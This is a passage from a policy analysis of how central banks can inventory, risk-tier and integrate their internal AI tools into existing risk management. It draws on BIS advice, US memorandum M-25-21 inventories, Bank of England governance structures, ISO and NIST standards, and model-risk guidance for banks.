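The BIS task force proposes that a team from several disciplines choose AI projects. The team analyses each proposed use and assigns it a risk level based on the sensitivity of the model's training data, the information it can access and its output. It then chooses controls based on that level, how much risk the institution will accept and whether an outside company supplies data or software. If the project still looks feasible, staff build and test the controls, adapt the computer systems where necessary, connect the tool to the institution's existing risk management and monitor it in use.

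Sensitivity is a sensible starting point for institutions that hold confidential information about every bank in the country, but it mainly measures the harm from a leak. An AI tool can also do harm by being wrong. Suppose a model uses published accounts to predict which banks will fail. The BIS method would still give the model a high risk level because its predictions are highly confidential. Their confidentiality would lead staff to protect them with passwords and encryption, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to check whether they are right.

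Chadwick and colleagues rank AI tools by purpose. They treat document search and administrative drafting as low-risk uses that need basic confidentiality safeguards and some checking of the output. Supervisory risk scores, market surveillance and the detection of unusual payments are higher-risk and call for stronger validation, audit trails, bias tests and an accountable senior person. A central bank needs to assess both the harm a tool's errors could cause and the sensitivity of the information it holds, because a tool whose errors would do little harm may still hold information that would start a bank run if it leaked.

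The BIS task force also separates the daily use of bought AI tools from newly developed projects. Daily use covers public services, such as web chatbots, and business software with built-in AI features, and it often involves non-sensitive information. The task force considers the risks of daily use "generally lower" because the services are established and predictable and the supplier's terms define the relationship.

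This argument is partly right. Millions of people have already run into the more obvious faults of a popular chatbot, whereas a model built by two economists may have had no other users. But much of the lower risk depends on the assumption that the tools don't handle sensitive information, which is often wrong. The Bank of England, for example, has cleared the Copilot tools in its office software to work with sensitive data. The tools' predictability is also doubtful, since the task force warns elsewhere in the report that a provider can change its terms without notice.

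A new project also gets scrutiny that a bought tool does not, because it has a budget, a plan and usually a meeting about what could go wrong. A supervisor can paste a bank's letter into a bought assistant without any of these, and hundreds of colleagues may be doing the same. The institution may also know less about a bought tool. Szczepanik (2025), in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*, notes that the SEC may have no access to the code or models behind its commercial systems. Whether a tool is bought or built therefore affects which tests a central bank can run on it, but is a poor guide to its risk tier.

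### The published registers

The fullest public examples are American. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, better known as memorandum M-25-21, Vought (2025) told federal agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list.

The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has 38 individual entries. Sixteen are in use, seven are pilots, and 15 are in development or on order. Twenty-one belong to the division that supervises banks. Its examiners have a document search engine, and its analysts have tools that check the data firms submit for errors. Another model sorts community banks, which are mostly small and local, by risk so that the Board can adjust how intensively examiners look at each one.

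A separate table covers common uses, which agencies may report in bulk. Between 1,001 and 5,000 people at the Board use chatbots to summarise long reports, and the table gives the same range for writing first drafts and unlocking smartphones by face recognition. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

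Measured against the eight fields, the Board's inventory describes the purpose of its tools well but gives little information about accountability. Each of the 38 entries names a division, but all list the same general contact instead of an owner. Some data descriptions are as short as "Internal – Firm Data". No column records a tool's role in decisions, although a few entries mention it. In the entry for a system that sorts public comments on proposed rules, for example, the Board explains that staff review every comment in full and use the software's summaries only as an aid. The risk management section is blank because agencies fill it in only for high-impact uses, and the Board reported none.

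The SEC listed 30 AI uses in 2024, including searching company filings and detecting possible market manipulation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The SEC's 2025 list was still current in October 2026. The SEC (2024) and the Federal Reserve Board have relabelled their AI programmes "super intelligence", the Board doing so after an executive order of 29 September 2026, so finding either agency's list now requires a different search term.

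The Bank of England's plans are more modest. Its AI strategy promises "a central repository of all AI projects" for sharing experience and good practice across the Bank, but does not mention publishing it or using it to rank risks. The strategy also does not count traditional econometric and statistical models as AI. M-25-21 does not exclude systems merely for being simple, and the Federal Reserve Board's list includes an econometric model, still in development, that would support its risk analysis of banks. A model could therefore be listed at the Federal Reserve but not at the Bank of England, even though its errors would do the same damage at both. A central bank that leaves simple models off its AI register should make sure they are on another list.

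### What counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on civil rights or privacy; access to things such as housing, insurance and credit; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets, which include sensitive government information. A tool can be high-impact even if a person approves everything it produces.

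The memorandum also lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, enforcing sanctions and hiring federal staff. An official who thinks a tool on that list is an exception has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For every high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the tool before deployment, with results in the real world in mind;
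- write an impact assessment, which someone who did not help to develop the tool reviews and the official accepting the risk signs;
- monitor the tool for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

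Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

According to GovExec (2026), federal agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses for 2025, nearly half of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. At least two financial regulators besides the Federal Reserve Board reported none. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, names the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the large mortgage-finance companies.

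The Board's model for community banks is the entry most open to question, because it helps determine how closely a public authority examines a private firm. The Board could reply that examiners also use their own judgement. Most of the financial regulators that GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, asked about their AI likewise said that its outputs inform staff decisions but are not the sole source for them. However, an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

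The Board's better argument rests on the list of protected interests. How often examiners visit a bank does not clearly affect any of them, and bank supervision does not appear in any of the 15 groups. The Board may well have applied the definition correctly. If so, M-25-21 does not require any of the seven practices for a model that guides bank examinations. The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. A central bank has to write its own tiers if it wants them to reflect the damage a supervisory tool could do.

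### Three tools in three tiers

One simple way to rank AI uses is by the role the output plays in a decision, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time. The table applies these criteria to three tools. All three handle confidential information, so they need strict access controls whatever their risk tier.

| Question | Internal document search | Plausibility check on banks' data | Risk score that decides which banks to inspect |
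|---|---|---|---|
| What does the output do? | Points staff to documents, which they read | Flags odd figures for an analyst | Determines where inspectors go |
| What would a mistake cost? | Time | A needless query, or a wrong figure in a bank's record | A troubled bank escapes inspection |
| Who would notice? | The reader | The bank, if the analyst queries a correct figure; perhaps a later check, if the tool misses a wrong one | Possibly nobody until the bank fails |
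| Tier | Low | Medium | High |

The search tool is in the low tier because staff still read the source. The Federal Reserve Board's examiner search engine, for example, returns documents "in original unaltered form". The search tool would move to a higher tier if it generated answers to questions, or if supervisors treated an empty result as evidence, as the supervisor did with the missing minutes.

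One of the Board's data checks works much like the tool in the second column. It predicts a range for each figure a firm reports, and an analyst compares the range with what the firm sent. If the check raises a false alarm, the firm has to explain a correct figure. A missed error is worse, but the analyst or later users of the data may still spot it. They would be much less likely to if the software corrected figures by itself or fed them straight into a risk score, and either change would put the check in the high tier.

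The risk score starts in the high tier because nobody inspects the banks it ranks as safe. Inspecting every bank on a fixed cycle, and using the score only to decide the order of inspections, would justify moving the score to the medium tier. Having a manager sign the inspection list would not justify the move, because the manager sees the same ranking and has no more information about the banks ranked as safe.

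An institution that scores such answers should base the tier on the worst one. If it averages them, a tool that scores 3 out of 3 for the consequences of a mistake and 1 on each of the other two questions gets about 1.7, which puts it in the middle tier even though a mistake could be disastrous.

### How a summarising tool climbs

A tool can move into a higher risk tier when people use it differently, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a supervisor starts using an assistant to summarise published reports that they would otherwise have skimmed, which is a low-risk use. A few months later, the supervisor uses it to summarise a bank's board papers and decide which parts to read. This use belongs in the medium tier because the assistant now influences what the supervisor sees. By the end of the year, the team has a backlog of thirty sets of papers, so it reads only the summaries and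 sends them to the managers who choose which banks to inspect. The summaries now serve much the same purpose as a risk score, but nobody has tested the assistant for that use.

M-25-21 allows for this kind of change. Its definition of a "significant modification" includes a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of use, and the impact assessment for a high-impact tool must provide for reassessment after such a modification. But a summarising tool starts well below the high-impact class. If an agency reports it in bulk, the agency records how many people have the tool, and a reader cannot tell which of them have stopped opening the original documents.

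A register should list uses rather than products. An assistant used for both meeting notes and board papers would have two entries, each with its own owner and risk tier. Staff also need an easily remembered rule for when to add an entry. They could add one whenever they give the tool a new kind of confidential document, stop reading the source, or pass the output to someone who will use it to make a decision.

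### How registers go wrong

A supplier can switch on an AI feature in software that a central bank has used for ten years. The bank signs no new contract, so nobody fills in a form to register the feature. The definition of an AI system in M-25-21 leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. This spares agencies from assessing every spellchecker, but it could also exempt a new "summarise" button in the program where examiners keep their files. The technology department can catch most of these features by keeping them off until someone has registered them, and by requiring suppliers to announce them in advance.

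Staff may also use unapproved tools, a practice known as shadow AI. The BIS task force suggests looking for it in network traffic to the main public AI services, and blocking public models except for harmless activities. Neither measure will stop someone from photographing a page and uploading it from their own phone. Giving staff a good approved tool may do more, because it removes much of the temptation. Promising not to punish people who report what they have been using may also do more.

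The people who want a tool often help choose its risk tier. They know the tool best, but they also have the most to lose from a high tier, which brings tests and delay. At the SEC, each division is to answer questions about its own AI uses and certify every year that its list is complete and identifies the high-impact uses. Szczepanik, as chief AI officer, planned to review every form. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also has its divisions vet their own entries. Under the FDIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compliance Plan*, specialists then review the answers, and the agency may audit technology platforms that include AI, which provides a useful check that doesn't depend on what the divisions report.

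*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a database built from the agencies' reports, counts 110 uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact but decided were not, about one for every four they kept as high-impact. Many of these decisions may be right, since AI can play a minor part in an important process. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of their reasons for such decisions, but it requires no reasons when a division concludes that its tool never fell into a presumed category. All 38 entries in the Federal Reserve Board's inventory have "n/a" in the column for justifying a "not high-impact" label. A central bank could do better by having someone outside the business area confirm every tier and by re-examining a few randomly chosen low-tier entries each quarter.

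Entries also go out of date. In the Board's 2025 inventory, the entry for one system for public comments still describes its first release as "expected in mid-November 2024", but also lists the system as in use since that month. Another model, which sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk, is listed as a pilot since October 2019, so either the entry is out of date or the pilot has lasted more than five years.

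Earlier lists were worse. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it analysed for 2022, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Annual reminders evidently have limited effect. A stricter method would be to let each entry expire after a year unless its owner renews it, and to cut off the tool's access to data when the entry expires. The technical means may already exist. The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) includes, among its safeguards for high-impact AI, blocking access to sensitive information that an approved use does not need. Access could be blocked in the same way for a use whose approval had lapsed.

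### Whether to publish the register

The World Bank's *From data to inference*, a blog post about central banks in developing economies, argues for openness because people cannot use their data protection rights if they do not know that a central bank is using AI to work out things about them that no single dataset contains. For example, AnaCredit is the European Central Bank's database of loans to companies and other legal entities. It is not supposed to be about individuals, but an entity's name can include a person's name, which may be enough to identify them when combined with an address.

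The World Bank staff want each entry in a central bank's AI inventory to show what personal data the tool may process, whether it influences decisions, and whether it draws inferences about individuals, including people who never supplied any data. They call this institutional transparency, but they ask central banks only to maintain the inventory and do not say who should be able to read it.

Supervisors have good reasons to keep some details of their AI tools secret. A bank that knew which ratios a risk model relied on could improve just those ratios before each reporting date. An attacker who knew the supplier and version of a tool would know which weaknesses to try. Even a description of a tool's purpose might reveal which kind of firm a supervisor was investigating.

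These reasons justify withholding details, but rarely a whole entry. The Federal Reserve Board has disclosed that it uses a model to sort community banks by risk, and has named the reports that supply the data. A bank can learn almost nothing from this about how to improve its rating, but it learns that a model is involved and can ask about it.

Some entries will still have to stay secret. At the SEC, divisions can propose uses to withhold, and the agency plans to have its chief AI officer and lawyers review each request. Readers of the public list still cannot tell where entries have been left out. An authority could solve this by publishing the number of withheld entries in each risk tier, so that a parliamentary committee would know how many tools to ask about in private.

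## Placing AI risk in existing risk management

An AI register lists a central bank's AI tools and how much harm each could do. The bank still has to decide how much of that risk to accept, who pays for the controls, and who needs to know when a control fails. Central banks already have people who make these decisions for fraud, fires and cyberattacks. The BIS report on AI governance and the policy brief by Chadwick and colleagues both recommend that the same people make them for AI.

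### The system already in place

Risk management in a central bank starts with its governing body, usually a board, which sets the risk appetite, or the amount and kind of risk the bank will accept. A stated appetite is hard to apply, because a supervisor who reads that the bank has "a low appetite for data leaks" still doesn't know whether to upload a file. Institutions therefore turn appetites into measurable tolerances or targets. The Bank of England, for example, aims for the system that settles payments between banks to be available at least 99.95% of the time.

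Staff also keep a risk register, which lists things that could go wrong and gives each an owner, an estimate of its likelihood and harm, and a set of controls. Unlike an AI register, it is organised by risk, so one chatbot could appear several times, under leaks, wrong answers and dependence on its supplier. Separate policies on operations, security, data protection and procurement set out the controls in detail.

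Many institutions divide risk management according to the three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is a risk team that sets standards and challenges the first line. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the other two lines and are independent of them.

The Bank of England follows this model closely. Its Court of Directors approves the tolerances. The governor has overall executive responsibility for risk management and delegates the first-line work to the deputy governors, the chief operating officer and the directors below them. The Risk Directorate is the second line. Its head reports to the governor but also has an indirect reporting line to the non-executive director who chairs the audit and risk committee, which makes it harder for a governor to withhold bad news. An executive risk committee, chaired by a deputy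 governor, meets at least six times a year. Every quarter, risk reports go through it to the audit and risk committee and Court. If a risk exceeds its tolerance, staff must produce a plan to bring it back within an agreed time.

Each year, the Bank's directors also confirm that their areas have complied with its rules on risk and internal control. Court uses these confirmations in its own review. In 2025–26 the exercise found weaker controls in a small number of cases, which the annual report does not identify.

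The Bank says little about AI in its account of risks. It sorts its principal risks into operational, financial, compliance and financial reporting risks, and lists AI as one of eight operational themes, alongside ageing technology and staffing. In a two-sentence entry, the Bank writes that AI adoption is accelerating and bringing new tools and efficiencies, and that an AI policy governs safe and ethical use, with oversight from an Internal Innovation Committee. The entry includes no examples of what could go wrong, although more than 80% of the Bank's staff have access to large language models. The only AI danger described in the risk section is in the entry on security, where the Bank notes that attackers are also using AI.

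The Bank's AI strategy of August 2025 described an AI governance committee. The annual report does not explain whether the Internal Innovation Committee has replaced it or exists alongside it.

A faulty AI forecast could be especially hard to place. The risk framework covers how the Bank carries out policy, while its statutory committees, such as the one that sets interest rates, are responsible for the risks of the policy decisions themselves. An error caused by staff running a model carelessly would be an operational failure, but one caused by the committee trusting a reasonable model too much would look more like a policy risk, which the Risk Directorate does not manage. The Bank monitors risks to setting and communicating monetary policy, so the forecast would probably get some attention. But it is unclear who, apart from the committee's own members, would challenge how heavily the committee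 relied on it.

### What the BIS report adds

The BIS report of January 2025 gives detailed advice on fitting AI into this kind of system. It was written by a task force of the Consultative Group on Risk Management, which brings together the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. Alejandro de los Santos of the Bank of Mexico and Angela O'Connor of the BIS led the task force. Its members reviewed published work, existing standards and their own answers to a questionnaire, and "did not identify any entirely new approaches" to managing AI risks. As risk managers, they may have been inclined to favour existing methods, but they had looked for something better and could have recommended it.

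The report sorts AI risks into eight types. The examples below come from the report, and the last column shows which team would most likely handle each risk in a typical central bank.

| Risk type | Example | Likely team |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The bank adopts AI without a clear aim | Senior executives |
| Operational | Staff understand the tools so poorly that they depend on suppliers | The business area and human resources |
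| Information security, privacy and cyber | A tool stores what staff type and leaks it to other users | Security and data protection |
| Information and communication technology | A tool for reading documents also has permission to delete them | Technology |
| Third party | The bank relies on one supplier and has little power to negotiate | Procurement |
| Model | Authoritative-sounding output discourages staff from checking it | Model validators, if the bank has any |
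| Environmental, ethical and social | Biased data lead to discriminatory results | Legal or human resources, if anyone |
| Reputational | A controversy over any of the above reaches the press | Communications |

The list is useful for prompting staff to think of risks, but its categories overlap. Reputational damage is mostly a consequence of the other seven risks, so a bank that scores it separately may count the same harm twice. An appendix to the report puts ethical and environmental risks under AI models, whereas the main text treats them as a separate type. If risk specialists can classify the same risk in two ways, busy staff will too.

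The report assigns AI duties to each of the three lines. Business areas look for worthwhile uses, assess their risks, add technical controls such as tests for robustness and bias, and keep their staff's training up to date. They also watch for data drift, when new data stop resembling the data a model learned from. The risk team develops the method for assessing risks, helps decide whether a use fits the bank's risk appetite, writes policies, supervises compliance with the law and ethical principles, and designs training. Auditors examine security, fairness and transparency, and recommend improvements as the technology changes.

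Under this arrangement, the business areas do most of the testing. The report mentions model validators elsewhere, but it does not list model testing among the risk team's duties. A risk officer could therefore support a new tool based on tests run by the people who built it.

The Bank of England's strategy also departed from the BIS table by making the AI governance committee, rather than the risk team, responsible for AI policies. The committee's co-chairs run the data and technology departments. People who build tools know which rules are workable, so they may write better policies than a risk officer would. But this means the first line writes its own rules, which is safe only if the Risk Directorate can reject them.

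The report ends with ten actions. About half of them can be part of a central bank's existing technology governance, although the BIS says all of them can.

| Action | Existing work or something new? |
|---|---|
| Set up an AI committee from several disciplines | Either, because an existing committee can take on the job |
| Define principles for responsible use | New document |
| Establish an AI framework and update existing guidance | Partly new, partly revision |
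| Maintain an inventory of AI tools | New document |
| Map tools to the processes and people they affect | New document |
| Assess risks and controls in detail | Existing work with AI questions added |
| Monitor regularly | Existing work with new software and a policy on AI incidents |
| Report anomalies and incidents | Existing process that now also informs the AI committee |
| Develop staff skills | Existing training with new courses |
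| Review and adapt the framework | Existing reviews, probably more often |

Even a central bank that fully integrates AI into its existing risk management will therefore need to write several new documents. The BIS describes the ten actions as having "proven useful", but its report does not compare central banks that took them with those that did not. The actions are the considered advice of practitioners, and nobody has yet shown how much harm they prevent.

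The advice on risk appetite is harder to follow. The BIS wants senior management to decide how much AI risk to take before the bank adopts the tools, and suggests starting with internal processes that are not critical. The BIS acknowledges that generative AI is inherently imprecise, so a bank that wants the benefits may have to tolerate some errors. Yet one of its suggested controls is to use only AI results that staff can explain. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular sentence, so that control would, if applied strictly, ban the chatbots that most central banks already use. A limit tied to a particular use would work better. For example, staff could use a chatbot to summarise a report, but would have to find any figure from the summary in the original before publishing it.

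### Confidential data in a chatbot

Suppose a supervisor has twenty minutes before a meeting to read a 90-page report from a bank that is running short of cash. The central bank's approved AI assistant cannot handle a document that long, so the supervisor pastes the text into a public chatbot. The chatbot's supplier may store the text, use it to train later models and accidentally reveal it to other users, all dangers that the BIS report describes.

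A central bank organised like the Bank of England could record the risk as follows. The entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Time pressure, an approved tool that cannot do the job, and confusion about which documents staff may upload |
| Event | Staff put confidential supervisory data into an AI service that the central bank has not approved |
| Possible harm | A leak reveals that a bank is short of cash, and its depositors rush to withdraw their money |
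| Owner | The deputy governor in charge of supervision |
| Risk types | Information security and privacy, third party, operational (legal, compliance and people), reputational |
| Controls | Clear classes of data, an approved tool that handles long files, a filter that blocks uploads, training, and a procedure for asking suppliers to delete data |
| Indicator | The number of uploads blocked each month, and the share of harmless test files that the filter catches |
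| Threshold for escalation | A confirmed leak goes to the heads of security and data protection at once and to the governor the same day; the executive risk committee is told if the filter catches under 90% of test files |
| Who may accept the remaining risk | The deputy governor, if it is within the board's tolerance; otherwise only the board |

The deputy governor is better placed to own this risk than the head of security, who would run the filter but can't give supervisors more time to read or forbid them to use AI for a certain kind of document. The deputy governor can do both, and also decides how much the supervisors' work depends on AI.

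The indicator needs two numbers because the count of blocked uploads can mislead on its own. Suppose the filter stops 45 uploads in a month. If it catches 90% of attempts, staff tried about 50 times and five uploads got through. If it catches only 60%, staff tried 75 times and 30 got through. A chart of blocked uploads would look the same in both cases, although the second has six times as many leaks. The security team should therefore regularly send harmless test files marked as confidential and count how many the filter stops.

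A deputy governor who accepts the remaining risk accepts the chance that someone will get past reasonable controls. This does not permit a leak, because disclosing supervisory secrets may be a crime, which a deputy governor has no power to approve. Declaring zero tolerance for leaks does not remove the risk, so a board would do better to set a minimum standard for the controls. Because the deputy governor benefits from faster supervision, the risk team should record its own opinion and be able to take a disagreement to the board's risk committee.

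An approved tool needs a separate entry. The BIS lists limiting prompts to non-sensitive data as an example control, while the Bank of England has cleared its Copilot tools for sensitive material. The Bank's position is defensible if the contract and the technical settings keep the data under its control. But an assistant that can search shared folders might still show a bank's confidential information to a colleague who has no right to see it, even if no data leaves the organisation. The BIS advice on databases fits this case well. Staff should establish how sensitive the data are, apply the controls for that level, decide which people and systems may have access, and watch for misuse.

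At the Bank of England, the data protection officer works in the same division of the Risk Directorate that decides the consequences for staff who break internal policies. This should help the Bank investigate quickly, but it may also discourage the supervisor from reporting the upload, because the people who most need to know about it work alongside those who would decide the punishment. The Bank could reduce this problem by promising lighter treatment to anyone who reports a mistake the same day.

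### Four standards with much in common

Central banks can choose from several recognised methods for assessing such risks. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the most general. It describes a cycle for managing any risk, in which an organisation establishes the context, identifies and analyses a risk, decides whether it is acceptable, treats it if necessary, and monitors it. It contains nothing specific to AI. Its advantage is that it is familiar, because existing risk frameworks often build on it.

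ISO/IEC 23894 applies that cycle to AI. According to the BIS, organisations following the standard should consider the effects on individuals, including bias and damage to their rights, and on the social and cultural values of the groups affected. This broadens a central bank's risk register, which tends to measure harm to the central bank itself. Such a register might rate a tool that screens candidates for bank boards as low risk because a wrong flag does the central bank almost no harm, even though the candidate could lose a job.

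ISO/IEC 42001 focuses more on the organisation than on individual risks. It sets requirements for a management system, covering leadership, planning, resources, operation, evaluation and improvement, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. A certificate shows that the organisation has processes for managing AI, but not that a particular model is accurate, so it may be most useful to a central bank as something to ask suppliers for. The BIS summary makes the standard sound narrower than it is by describing leaders setting a "privacy policy" and staff improving "privacy management practices". The standard requires a policy on AI, of which privacy is only one part.

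The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four functions. "Govern" sets policies and roles, "map" establishes the context and identifies the risks, "measure" analyses and tracks them, and "manage" ranks them by priority and responds to them. The framework also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, security, explainability and fairness, which staff can use as a list of things to test for.

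The four documents overlap a great deal. NIST's "map", "measure" and "manage" functions are much the same as identifying, analysing and treating a risk under ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's "govern" function both cover policies, roles and commitment from senior management, and all four documents include monitoring. The BIS regards the ISO standards on AI as complementary because they address different layers of an organisation, and adds ISO/IEC 38507, which is for governing bodies. That describes their purposes fairly, but a central bank that applied each document separately would assess the same chatbot several times. It could avoid most of this repeated work by keeping the ISO 31000 cycle it probably has, adding the questions about people from ISO/IEC 23894, and using NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI as a checklist for tests.

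### Advice written for firms

Much of the newest guidance is for the firms that central banks supervise. The Financial Stability Board addresses its 12 sound practices to financial institutions. It calls them a "menu" and does not intend to create an international standard. Four practices concern the whole organisation, six concern individual AI uses, and the last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. DIGIT reports that the third practice in the final version of October 2026 is to integrate AI risks into existing risk management, with suitable documents and records. The fourth is to keep revising the arrangements as AI changes.

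The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and supervisor, likewise addressed its October 2026 guidelines on AI risk management to financial institutions. In its November 2025 consultation draft, it proposed that firms judge each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The BIS report and the brief by Chadwick and colleagues are unusual in addressing central banks' own use of AI.

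An authority can follow most of the advice written for firms, but should be careful with the parts about size. The Financial Stability Board allows smaller and less complex institutions to adopt only the practices relevant to them, and suggests stronger ones for institutions that are large, highly connected or using AI in critical functions. A small country's central bank may have only 200 staff yet run the main payment system and supervise every bank. It should choose its controls according to those functions rather than its headcount.

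The Financial Stability Board also points out that not adopting AI can be risky, a point missing from the BIS list of risks. A firm without AI may be worse at detecting fraud. Similarly, a supervisor that bans AI may miss a failing bank because its staff could not read everything. That risk belongs in the register alongside the risk of a leak.

### The argument over integration

The best reason to manage AI risks alongside other risks is that a board can then compare them. The Bank of England plans to invest £101 million in 2026–27, including £20 million to deal with ageing technology. Court, the Bank's board, accepts that modernisation will take years and that some risks will stay higher than the Bank would like in the meantime. If AI risks appear in the same reports as other risks, Court can weigh a better upload filter against replacing an old server. A separate AI office with its own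 budget and scoring system would make that comparison much harder.

Many AI failures are also familiar problems. For example, an institution can stop a document-reading tool or an AI agent from deleting files by restricting its permissions, which is ordinary work for a technology department. A separate AI office would have to ask that department for help anyway.

Integration also spares staff some paperwork. A supervisor who wants a new tool may already have to answer questions from the security, data protection and procurement teams. A separate AI process would repeat many of those questions, and the supervisor might use a public chatbot instead to avoid the extra work.

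The main objection is that specialists may each find their part of a risk acceptable even when the whole is dangerous. The confidential upload would fall under at least four headings in the Bank of England's report: security, third parties, AI and compliance. The security team might rate the risk as moderate because its filter stops most uploads. The procurement team has no contract with the chatbot's supplier, so it has nothing to review. The data protection officer finds few personal details because the document is about a bank. All three assessments are reasonable, but none of them covers the possibility that a leak could start a bank run. The BIS recognises that AI risks interact in complicated ways and asks for a "holistic view", but dividing risks into eight types does not produce one, so someone has to combine the separate assessments.

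Another objection is that risk officers may lack the skills to judge AI. The BIS warns that staff who know little about AI will depend too much on suppliers, and this applies to risk officers too. An officer who can't tell a good test from a bad one will end up checking only whether the form is complete. The Bank of England is also losing 446 people through a voluntary departure scheme, equivalent to nearly 8% of its average headcount last year, though it reports having put controls in place against the loss of key skills. However, a separate AI office would not create more experts. If a central bank has three people who understand language models, it has to choose whether they build tools or challenge the people who do. A small central bank might borrow a reviewer from another.

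The normal reporting calendar is also slow. A problem that begins a week after a quarterly report closes will go unreported for almost three months unless somebody escalates it. A director's annual confirmation may describe a tool that its supplier has since changed several times. Official guidance also falls behind. The Financial Stability Board consulted on its practices in June 2026, and by October, according to DIGIT, it had added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

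These objections justify changing the existing system more than replacing it. A central bank can speed up its reviews without creating a new office, and the shortage of experts would affect either system. The division of risks among specialist teams is harder to fix within the existing system, because every team can do its job properly and still miss the problem.

### Committees inside the existing structure

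Most authorities have compromised by having an AI committee or officer work within the existing structure. They differ mainly in how much power they give the committee or officer.

| Arrangement | What the AI body does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An existing committee takes on AI, as the BIS allows | Guides AI use and receives reports of incidents | AI competes with everything else on the agenda |
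| An internal committee dedicated to AI or innovation, as at the Bank of England | Writes policies, advises business areas and oversees use | The people promoting AI may also be setting its limits |
| A chief AI officer, as in American agencies | Coordinates AI use and can waive safeguards for a high-impact use | Other executives may leave AI risk to that officer |

The Bank of England's committee is a good starting point because it brings specialists together while leaving business areas in charge of their own tools. Such a committee should be able to suspend a tool while it investigates. It should not accept a risk on an executive's behalf, because its members would then share the decision and none of them would be individually answerable for it. In the confidential-data example, the committee could have the chatbot blocked immediately, but the deputy governor would still have to decide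 whether supervision could safely keep using AI for bank reports.

The committee can also keep one entry for the whole event so that its risks are not split up. Security, procurement and data protection staff would add their assessments to that entry. Its single owner would have to describe the worst plausible result in a sentence, such as "A leak could start a run on a bank", which is hard to rate as moderate.

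The central bank can list events that trigger an immediate review, so that it doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled one. Good candidates are a change to the underlying model, new permissions or data for a tool, a more important use for the tool's output, and a serious failure of the same product elsewhere. The risk team should also be able to call a review, since a business area that is pleased with a tool may not notice that its use has changed.

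Such triggers would help if a supplier updated the chatbot overnight and it then misstated a rule supervisors rely on. If the contract requires notice of updates, the notice can go straight to the tool's owner, who asks the new version a fixed set of questions about the rules before supervisors use it. If the supplier gives no notice, the owner will find the error only by asking those questions regularly. With a weekly check, supervisors could be exposed to the wrong rule for up to seven days, and the executive in charge has to decide whether that is short enough.

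## Testing and monitoring models, built or bought

Asking a chatbot the same questions every week will show whether it has got worse, but not whether it was good enough to use in the first place. Commercial banks have long had to check whether their own models are good enough, because a bank that underestimates how many borrowers will default may hold too little capital. Their supervisors use the term "model risk" for the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or used wrongly. A central bank that needs rules for testing its own AI can start with the supervisors' guidance for banks.

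### The rules written for banks

The best-known text on the subject is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. Much of it concerns validation, in which people independent of a model's builders test whether the model is fit for its stated use. Validators judge whether the design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what happened, for example last year's predicted defaults with the real ones. The guidance told banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate the models they bought as well as those they built.

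A good test requires more than independence. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) also asks for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A central bank could lack any of these. An economist may not want to fail a model that a friend built, an auditor may not know how language models go wrong, and a junior validator may report a fault without anyone having to respond.

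The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned banks not to rely on users to find errors, because users are less likely to question a result that suits them. Similarly, a supervisor whose tool wrongly rates a bank as safe has little reason to question the rating, because it means one fewer visit to make.

The British equivalent is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Those banks must keep an inventory of models, put a senior manager in charge of model risk, set standards for building and using models, validate them independently, and have a plan for models that perform badly. Since April 2026 they have also had to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23, according to the regulator's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation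 April 2026* (2026).

SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than SR 11-7, which covered only methods that produce "quantitative estimates". The British definition also allows qualitative output, so a language model that reads a bank's minutes and describes the board as weak fits it much better than it fits the SR 11-7 definition.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and the main kinds of validation, but drops the annual review and lets banks choose a timetable to suit each model. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of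 models leads to unsafe practices.

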